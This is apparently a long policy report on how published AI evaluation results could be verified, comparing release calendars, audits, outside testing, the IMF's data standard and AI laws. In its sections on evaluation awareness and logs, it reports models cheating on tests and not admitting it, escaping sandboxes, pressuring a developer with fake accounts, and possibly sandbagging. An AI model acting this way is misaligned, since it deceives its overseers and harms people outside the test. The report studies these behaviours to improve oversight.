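- **A misconfigured run.** The hosting company returned error messages for 15 questions, and the scoring program counted them as wrong answers. The model got 216 of the other 285 right, which is 75.8% and over the threshold.
- **Unreported runs.** The model's true rate is 75%. The developer tested it on five different sets of 300 questions and published the lowest score, which would be about 72% on average. In a safety test, the low score is the flattering one.

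### Seven approaches and five claims

In the table, "yes" means that the approach would usually expose a false claim.

| Approach | Publication | Computation | Identity | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release calendar | Yes | No | No | Partly: only for tests on the list | No |
| Revision policy | Partly: only for changes after release | Partly: only for errors the developer finds | No | Partly: only for scores it replaces | No |
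| Methodology summary | No | Partly: impossible or odd figures | No: the developer's word | No: the developer's word | Partly: experts can judge the design |
| Outside retest | No | Yes | Partly: if the tester can use the public product | No | Partly: a different test may disagree |
| Audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the model changes | Partly: depends on the records | Partly: can compare tests with real use |
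| Accredited laboratory | No | Yes, within its scope | Partly: as for a retest | No | Partly: as for a retest |
| Sequestered testbed | No: sets its own dates | Yes, for its own score | No: takes the version submitted | Partly: only for systems submitted to it | Partly: rules out leaked questions |

A release calendar would reveal neither fault here, because the developer published the promised score on schedule. A revision policy would help only after someone noticed the 15 error messages. The developer would then have to publish 75.8% beside the old 72% and explain the change, which is more than OpenAI did when it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores.

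A methodology summary lets readers calculate the interval and confirm that 72% of 300 is a whole number of questions. It can't reveal errors that its writer hasn't noticed. For example, an honest developer who didn't know that 15 replies were error messages would still report 300 questions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness instead of a gap in the model's abilities. A template could prompt developers to check by asking for the number of empty or failed replies.

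Evidence from other sciences suggests that disclosure helps but leaves many errors in place. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research showing that results are more reproducible in journals that require data sharing. It also cites a finding that about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors. Other researchers can find these errors in the public code, but only if they read it.

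### Misconfigured runs and unreported runs

An outside tester who ran the same 300 questions with a working set-up would expect about 227 correct answers, 11 more than the developer reported. Chance could explain a small gap. If 30 of the questions were toss-ups for the model and its other answers never changed, two runs would typically differ by about 4 correct answers. A gap of 11 is much larger than that, and the tester could ask the developer for the answers from its run and find the error messages among them.

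The same tester couldn't detect the unreported runs. On fresh questions the gap would average 3 points, less than the 3.6-point standard error of the difference between two such scores. A much longer retest could show that 72% was too low, but not whether the developer ran the evaluation once and scored low by chance or ran it five times and published the lowest score.

The longer retest would still solve the practical problem, since readers would have a better estimate of the model's score whatever the developer had left out. But it works only when there is a published score to retest. The cybersecurity researcher Thorsten Holz writes about findings that outsiders might never hear of. His *Who checks what AI can do?* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits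 the companies for reporting this, but outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify it.

An auditor has the best chance of finding unreported runs, by comparing the developer's list of runs with its log of computing time. But a test of 300 short questions uses very little computing time, so four extra runs might not show up even in a log that would reveal a secret training run. The auditor would probably have to rely on the evaluation software's logs or on what staff say.

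Logs can also show how the model got its answers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI asked the models about it, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal it either, so AISI has staff and a monitoring model review the runs. If the model in the example had internet access, some of its 216 correct answers could have come from a search engine. An outside tester would see this in its own runs but would need the developer's logs to see it in the original ones.

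### Which model the tester is using

Checking a model's identity seems easy when the model is commercially available. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Google gave few details with Gemini 2.5 but has since published a methodology document with its releases. For Gemini 3, Google disclosed that the model's SWE-bench Verified scores were averages of 10 trials, run through the public interface with three simple tools. An outsider could send the same tasks to the same service.

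Biology results are harder to verify because safeguards may change which model answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is the one most people can use. When those safeguards block a biology request, Anthropic answers with an older model, Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone testing Fable on biology questions could therefore end up grading Opus 5 on some of them. An outsider would need special access to test the underlying model, and would have to trust the developer about which version they were using.

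An accredited laboratory would face the same difficulty. Its entries match those for an outside retest because it is also an outside tester. But it has shown that it can run and grade such tests accurately, so readers would have more reason to believe its 75% result than an unknown tester's.

A sequestered testbed would run the model on its own hidden questions and publish a new score rather than check the 72%. If the new score were 76% on 3,000 questions, the interval would run from about 74.5% to 77.5%, so readers could be confident that the model would exceed 75% on questions of that kind only if they accepted a narrower margin of error.

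### Access and evidence

The more a tester or auditor can see, the more it can check, but the access that the leading AI companies promised in September 2026 doesn't by itself verify any result. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which the American think tank Brookings published late that month, makes this point in its title and asks how to ensure that evaluators' results are useful.

Suppose an evaluator spends a month in the developer's office and reports that it had full access and found no serious problems with the biology test. Readers still don't know whether it opened the run log, regraded any answers or counted the runs. The evaluator would help readers far more by reporting that it regraded all 300 replies, found 15 error messages and found records of only one run. Other experts could then dispute the findings or ask what the evaluator had skipped.

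Evaluators may also struggle to use the access they get. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the AI agents they used for analysis often produced work that was "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The terms of OpenAI's newer programme limit the evidence evaluators can gather. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. METR has argued that outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including the training code.

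Contracts can also keep evaluators from publishing what they find. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express describes one that can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. An evaluator under such restrictions could find the 15 error messages and not be allowed to disclose them.

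In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum already asks for transparency about methods and findings. For a score like the 72%, an evaluator could go further and list, for each of the five claims, which records it examined, how large a sample it took, what it found and what the company redacted. This would take little extra work and reveal few secrets.

Even without supporting evidence, an evaluator's statement can be useful if it contradicts the company that granted the access, as METR's did about Anthropic's August report, though it would be much weaker evidence if it only said that everything was fine.

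### Evaluation awareness

Suppose an audit finds that the developer ran the test once, on the released model, and that the 72% is correct. Readers may still misjudge what the score means. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. If the developer claims that the model couldn't help someone make a biological weapon, 300 questions are fairly weak evidence. Other tests, such as trials in which people attempt laboratory work with and without the model, can provide stronger evidence.

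Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because it can affect every kind of test. Official statisticians don't have this problem, at least in this form. Goodhart's law is the idea, from monetary policy, that people start optimising for a measure instead of the goal behind it. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) argue that AI makes this especially hard to avoid because models can recognise an evaluation and detect its purpose.

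AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on its tests of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. The figure appears in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). With so few runs in which the thought never arose, AISI could hardly compare the model's behaviour with and without it. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated or changed its behaviour as a result.

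Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic also found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and acknowledged that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

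The improvement from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better training, greater awareness or both. In another case, during an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or awareness explains the improvement.

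It would be simpler if awareness always made models look safer. On 3 November, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published a study that found the opposite. They compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations, which they took from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the results:

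| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the model voiced awareness of a test | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| How often it respected warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 points less than in real use | The baseline |

A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models respected the warnings in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting them, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that suspects a trick may treat a genuine warning as part of it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample.

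Subtracting a standard amount for test awareness would not correct a score, because the gap in the study varied by 27 points between models and ran in the unexpected direction. In a biology test, a model might instead hide what it knows. If it could answer 228 of the 300 questions (76%), it would need to miss only 12 on purpose to score 72%, and those answers would look like any other mistakes.

### Why records don't solve it

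Disclosure rules and audits can verify what happened during a test, but a model that recognizes it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, may behave differently elsewhere. Even if a developer preregistered its test, published every run and opened its logs to an auditor, the records would accurately show only how such a model behaves when it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release.

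A model may write that it suspects a test, or researchers may find signs of the suspicion in its internal workings, which is why Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to those workings. But the model may have been aware of the test even if the log contains no such signs.

Developers could disclose much more about evaluation awareness than they do. Anthropic had a judge model score transcripts of its automated tests for evidence that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by the model. Scores reached the cut-off in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell whether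 the model was better or worse than it looked. Disclosure standards could require a methodology summary to include that estimate and the number of transcripts in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

The other approaches can help too:

- **Revision policies.** OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A developer could mark the point at which this happens and start a new series.
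- **Outside testers.** They can write new tests whose artificial features differ from those in the developer's tests. If a model behaves well in both, it is less likely that one set of clues explains the result.
- **Auditors.** They can compare test results with records of real use. This is probably the most valuable check, but OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to show up.
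- **Accreditors.** They could require laboratories to measure awareness in a standard way, so that two testers' figures mean the same thing.

A sequestered testbed adds little here. A model that has never seen the hidden questions can still tell that they are questions.

Test results are also still useful for some purposes. In OpenAI's study, models that did better on the test tended to do better in real use, so the scores helped rank them even though each one was too low. AISI's researchers argue that bad behaviour counts even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident in simulations. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would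 harm real people.

The two findings are compatible. A model that ignores warnings or attacks people in a test has shown that it can do so, and its developer should investigate. But the rate in the test may be far from the rate in real use, as it was for OpenAI's models, so neither good nor bad scores are safe to use as forecasts.

### Seeding known errors

The entries in the comparison table come from reasoning about how each approach works, and nobody seems to have tested them against each other. A study could do this by planting known faults in evaluation reports and counting which approaches find them. The organisers would need more than doctored reports, because some faults are visible only in the records behind a report. They could set up a mock developer with an openly available model, run logs, computing records and staff to interview, and then plant one fault for each claim:

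| Claim | Planted fault |
|---|---|
| Publication | A score changes after release without a notice |
| Computation | The scoring program counts error messages as wrong answers |
| Identity | The run used an earlier version of the model |
| Completeness | The report omits four of five runs |
| Validity | The organisers have trained the model to hide an ability when it recognises a test |

Each team would then get the material its approach allows. One would see only the published summaries, another could retest the model, and a third could read the records and question the staff. None would know which reports contained faults, and some reports would contain none, so that the organisers could also count false alarms. The organisers would have to investigate each alarm carefully, because if a quarter of ordinary research articles contain coding errors, the mock developer's staff will probably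 make some mistakes of their own.

The study would need about 100 faults for each approach to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an approach that catches 60% of faults from one that catches 40%. The cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe cost about $300,000 each, so 100 of them would cost about $30 million. Audits of single results would be much cheaper and would be enough to test the entries for computation, identity and completeness.

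The validity test would be the least convincing part, since a planted ability may differ from one that a model develops by itself. The results might also make audits look more effective than they are, because a mock developer has no trade secrets or share price to protect. The organisers could instruct some of its staff to redact documents, delay replies and refuse interviews, as real companies sometimes do, and see how many more faults the auditors then miss.

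## Whether voluntary standards are followed

Every check described so far requires the developer's cooperation. Nobody can compare a launch post with a release calendar if the developer has no calendar, and an auditor can't read records the company won't share. The SDDS, the IMF's voluntary standard for economic data, provides almost 30 years of evidence on whether governments follow it, and economists have studied whether they benefit from doing so.

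### How well countries follow the SDDS

At the end of 2023, 78 countries subscribed to the SDDS or its stricter version, SDDS Plus, up from 66 at the end of 2009. Quast counted 29 of them in SDDS Plus. In March 2026, Mauritius became the 32nd country to join SDDS Plus and the first in Africa, according to Channel Africa's *Mauritius becomes first African country to adopt IMF’s highest data transparency standard*.

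Quast measured subscribers' compliance by scoring every figure they were required to publish. A figure published within the standard's time limit scores 100. Late figures lose points in proportion to the delay, reaching zero when the delay equals the limit. Consumer prices, which are due within 30 days, would score 80 if they came out six days late. The index averages these scores and gives every country equal weight.

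From 2006 to 2023 the monthly average stayed between 92 and 99, which is very good for a voluntary scheme, though a few poorly performing countries account for much of its movement. The average has been lower and less stable since 2017. It also tends to drop in a crisis, when investors presumably want the data most. It fell mildly in the 2008 financial crisis, sharply in the pandemic and again when Russia invaded Ukraine.

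Government finance figures are the most delayed, especially in countries where regional governments raise much of the tax and statisticians have to collect data from many offices. Quast suspects money is part of the explanation. Spending on general public services shrank most around 2016 and 2017, just before the index dropped, and donors cut their funding for statistics in emerging economies between 2013 and 2017. The timing is consistent with this, but Quast's tests can only show that one change tends to come before the other.

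If that is right, most late figures come from overstretched statistics offices rather than governments with something to hide. A leading AI developer doesn't have that excuse, because it has already run the tests and writing them up would cost far less than running them did.

The index, like the SDDS, does not assess accuracy, so Argentina's false inflation figures would have scored 100 in every month they were published on time.

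Early subscribers also took years to comply. *The Effects of Data Transparency Policy Reforms* (Choi and Hashimoto, 2017) lists when emerging economies joined the SDDS and when they first met its requirements. The 17 that joined in 1996 all took three to five years. India, for example, subscribed in late 1996 and complied in late 2001. The 11 that joined from 2001 onwards all complied in the quarter they joined. A new AI standard will probably have many signatories after its first year, but far fewer that comply.

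### Does subscribing lower borrowing costs?

Governments that borrow from foreign investors pay a spread, the extra interest they have to offer above the rate on a very safe bond. Economists measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If investors trust a country more because it publishes its data properly, its spread should fall.

*Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?* (Cady 2005) found that spreads on new bonds fell by close to 20%, or about 55 basis points, after a country subscribed. That would save a government $5.5 million a year on $1 billion of borrowing. Cady's 2004 working paper of the same title had put the reduction at about 75 basis points. *Sovereign Borrowing Cost and the IMF's Data Standards Initiatives* (Cady and Pellechio 2006) used 320 bond issues from 26 countries and again found a reduction of about 20%. For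 countries that joined the GDDS, then the lower tier, the reduction was 8%.

The IMF's own evaluation office reran that second study and disputed its result. De Resende and Loyola (2016), in *On the Effect of IMF Data Standards Initiatives*, found two main problems. When a country issued no bonds in a quarter, the dataset reused the figure from its last bond. The model also used a straight line to represent all changes in world markets between 1991 and 2004, so a general fall in spreads could be mistaken for an effect of subscribing. When they allowed every quarter its own average, the estimated benefit shrank from nearly 20% to about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Removing the filled-in quarters had much the same effect. With 90 countries and data up to 2013, they found no reliable benefit.

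They also tested the intermediate step, whether subscribing makes a country less opaque to investors, and found no measurable difference in a sample of 30 countries.

Choi and Hashimoto designed their study partly to answer this criticism. They used the prices at which investors trade existing bonds, which are available for every quarter, and compared each country's spread in the year before it joined either tier with its spread in the year after. The short window leaves less time for other events to interfere. They found no pattern of change in growth, inflation, debt or three other indicators before countries joined, and no effect when they tested false joining dates.

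Spreads fell by about 75 basis points from an average of 550. The paper rounds this to 15%, but the sample was small, with up to 26 countries, and the standard error means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 2% to 23%. In one version that controlled for countries' credit ratings, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant, although another version with ratings gave a larger one. Both economists were working in the IMF department that runs the standards.

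*Improving Sovereign Financing Conditions Through Data Transparency* (Gonzalez-Garcia, 2022), also an IMF paper, used daily and quarterly bond data up to March 2020 and found that spreads were 10% to 14% lower a year after countries joined the SDDS. Overall, the evidence suggests a modest reward, though IMF staff produced nearly all of it.

Choi and Hashimoto's comparison of joining with compliance matters more for AI than their average result. The reduction was about 13% when they used the date each country joined, and about 9% when they used the date it actually met the requirements. The gap is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that investors rewarded compliance more than the promise to comply.

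Gonzalez-Garcia found that spreads fell by 30% to 40% for countries with weak institutions but did not fall for those with the strongest. This is probably because investors learn something new when a government they doubt subscribes, but very little when one they already trust does.

These studies measure what happens when a country joins, not whether investors punish one that later breaks the rules, so they provide little evidence about what would have deterred Argentina.

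### Who would reward an AI developer?

Stanley Fischer, a former deputy head of the IMF, wrote in 2003 that nothing would improve standards more than lower borrowing costs for countries that met them. To the extent this works, it does so because bondholders lose money if a government's figures are false and can demand a higher interest rate on the next bond. A similar incentive for an AI developer would require someone who loses money if its published results are false and can demand worse terms from it in future.

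Customers could push developers to follow voluntary standards, but a business that wants a model for coding has little reason to pay extra for a well-documented score, because it can learn more by trying several models on its own code than from any published benchmark. It has even less reason to pay for well-documented safety tests, because if a model helps somebody attack a hospital, the hospital suffers and not the customer.

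Investors have more at stake because a hidden safety problem could lead to lawsuits, a ban or a cancelled launch. But they also gain from flattering scores, at least until someone corrects them, and a shareholder who plans to sell soon may prefer not to know about such a problem.

Insurers come closest to bondholders, since they would pay for some of the damage. An insurer could charge less to a developer that published every evaluation run or let an auditor in, but it would need a record of past losses to set the discount, and that record is short for AI. The insurer would probably exclude the worst outcomes, such as a biological attack, from the policy.

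Governments could reward developers that follow a standard by buying only from them. This would affect companies that want public contracts, though a department that badly wanted the best model might waive the rule.

If AI developers resemble countries, a disclosure standard would help unfamiliar companies most. A new developer trying to sell to foreign banks might gain a lot from signing up. The best-known companies, whose models people worry about most, would gain the least, because customers buy from them anyway. They might even be worse off, since a developer that publishes all its runs will look worse than a rival that publishes only its best.

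### AI developers and reporting standards

No AI standard has a record like the SDDS's, because nobody monitors one in the same way. The closest equivalent is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compares three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The cards are for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

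Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then all three researchers settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports and eight were fully met somewhere. Individual tests did much worse:

| System card | Criteria at least partly met, best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
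| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

Some of these gaps could mislead a reader. OpenAI's card gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virus experiments. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for ignoring it, but OpenAI could have warned readers about how the format might limit the scores.

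Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with older Gemini models but left out human experts' scores. When researchers added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests. Anthropic reported results from a private 33-question test on bioweapons but did not publish even one redacted question.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who did the comparison, also helped write STREAM, and they accept that others might score the reports differently. A bigger limitation is that all three cards came out before STREAM did, so the study measures how much developers disclosed by habit, not whether they follow a standard they have accepted. The results also make the industry look more open than it is, because the researchers picked companies that were already among the most open. Some other companies had published no report for their main model or had disclosed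 too little to score.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies and a wider range of subjects, including training data and energy use as well as evaluations. The average disclosure score, out of 100, was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall came from stricter questions, and the index had also added new companies. Even so, scores did not climb steadily over two years of public scoring, as punctuality did after the IMF began monitoring release dates. IBM's score suggests that the other companies could disclose much more if they wanted to.

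The IMF had two advantages over Stanford. Countries had agreed to the rules before it started checking, and it could contact a named official when a figure was late.

### The White House pledge

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at a meeting with President Trump. NPR reported that the document signalled no government regulation for now and listed steps the companies would take voluntarily. They would monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

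That phrase covers almost everything described in the sections on third-party evaluation and audit. A company could satisfy it with SecureBio's four days of testing or with a year-long audit of its records. Anthropic could point to Accenture, despite Accenture's other business with the company, unless someone first defined "independent". The pledge as NPR reported it also leaves open:

- how much the outsider gets to see, and for how long
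- which standard the company has to meet
- whether the public sees the findings, and who decides on redactions
- what happens if the company ignores the findings or stops taking part

AEF-1 answers some of these questions, and the companies could have referred to it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

Companies' record on an earlier White House pledge gives some idea of whether they would follow voluntary standards. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including outside testing and better protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored what each had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 52% overall and only 17% for the security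 of model weights. A company that kept its commitments without disclosing it would also have scored badly, and companies have good reason to keep security measures private. Without disclosure, though, it is hard for the public to tell whether a company kept its commitments.

The new pledge has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it as part of its reason for bringing in four evaluators in November. But it gave those evaluators little leverage in negotiating their terms.

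### What the laws require

Laws that affect published results may require developers to publish them, let outsiders check them, or punish false statements. Most do only one or two of these.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, document the results and give that documentation to the AI Office when it asks. It doesn't require them to publish the results. The European Commission can demand access to a model and test it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, including for supplying misleading information.

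The Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. They publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Most leading developers signed in 2025, which shows that a voluntary code backed by law can attract signatures, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

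**California's SB 53**, signed in September 2025, is closer to a dissemination standard. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which amounts to a small revision policy. They may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full text for five years.

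SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer in the earlier example reported 72% on a biology test and so stayed below its 75% threshold. If 15 error messages had lowered the score without anyone noticing, the developer would probably not be liable, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If it had run the test five times and published only the lowest score, the state would have a much better case. But the state would first have to learn about the other four runs, perhaps from an employee, and the law protects some whistleblowers.

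The rule wouldn't cover OpenAI's misleading ARC-AGI-3 comparison, since puzzle games have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Laws against deceptive advertising could apply to such scores, but OpenAI's footnote about the harness would be a strong defence.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements. The law also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

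Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, concerns AI models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order sets up a classified process for measuring what models can do and deciding which are "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to these models, far longer than SecureBio had with Astra, before they go to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure.

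The public will learn little from these tests, and there are good reasons to classify a detailed account of how well a model can break into computers. The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, since they have security clearances and take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and could delay a developer's launch.

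| Rule | Must developers publish? | Do outsiders check? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No; documentation goes to the AI Office | The Commission can | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | Usually, for signatories | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| SB 53 | Yes, summaries for catastrophic risks | Not required, but developers must disclose any involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
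| RAISE Act | Yes, safety protocols | Not required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | No; the process is classified | The government does, if the developer takes part | None; taking part is voluntary |
| White House pledge | Not stated | An "auditor or evaluator" | None |

Penalties vary enormously. Brundage and colleagues estimate that $1 million would pay for roughly one moderate audit, so the largest developers could treat a $1 million fine in California as a minor expense, though the damage to their reputation might worry them more. The maximum European fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million.

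None of these laws requires every developer to hire an outside evaluator. They also don't require developers to announce their tests in advance, so a company can obey all of them and still choose which ordinary benchmarks to report.

### Paying companies with legal protection

Some legislators have tried to create the reward that the market doesn't offer. The nonprofit Fathom has pushed for laws that recognise "independent verification organizations". Under these bills, the state approves private bodies to check AI developers, and developers choose whether to be checked.

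The original version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to give developers certified by an approved body a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The bill did not become law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of proposals for outside assessment in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

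Protection from lawsuits could be worth far more to a developer than a few basis points are to a government, so such a law might well persuade the leading companies to join. It would also make a bad certificate more harmful. Someone hurt by a certified model could find it harder to win compensation because a verifier had made a mistake or been lenient to keep a client. The SDDS gives countries no such protection, and holders of Argentine bonds lost no legal rights when the IMF's website listed Argentina as compliant.

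### Legal duties and immature methods

People who want legal duties point out that a company expecting a bad result can stay out of a voluntary scheme or leave it, and these are the companies the scheme most needs. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that legislation should require outside evaluations and settle how extensive they have to be. This would help evaluators in negotiations. If the law had guaranteed SecureBio 20 business days with Astra, OpenAI would have had to provide them or delay the launch. A law would also prevent rivals that skip the tests from undercutting a careful company.

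The history of official statistics only partly supports this. The IMF's real leverage over Argentina came from a binding treaty. But countries became more punctual under the SDDS without any legal duty, and Greece misreported its deficit despite having a legal duty, because Eurostat couldn't audit the underlying records. A law that requires truthful scores but gives nobody access to the run logs could fail in the same way.

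Those who prefer voluntary rules reply that nobody knows enough yet to write good tests into law. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which wants effective outside assessment, acknowledges that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Tests also go out of date quickly, as OpenAI found with the prompt injection tests it dropped. If a law had required those tests, developers would now have to report scores that are almost useless to readers, and would have less time for better tests.

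Current benchmarks will become obsolete, which is a strong argument against naming tests or pass marks in a statute. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to publish what they ran and not to mislead people about it. SB 53 names no benchmark, and its ban on false statements will make as much sense for the models of 2030 as for today's. Most of what a release calendar or methodology summary would require, such as the number of runs and the model version, will also still matter then.

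Voluntary standards can also supply details that a law leaves out. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks, so a standard such as STREAM could gain some legal weight without further legislation. Similarly, the American securities regulator recognises accounting rules written by a private board. A legislature may therefore write a better law if it waits for evaluators to agree on a standard, provided that they do agree and the legislature eventually acts.

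Companies that expect a voluntary standard to become law have more reason to keep it weak while it is being written. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, left detailed elicitation methods out of its public tier. Any law that relied on AEF-1 would also have the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in it, such as the lack of any provision on people who have recently worked for the developer.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed the hardest part, annual outside audits paid for by large developers, until 2030. That would have given auditors more than four years to work out their methods and train staff, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.
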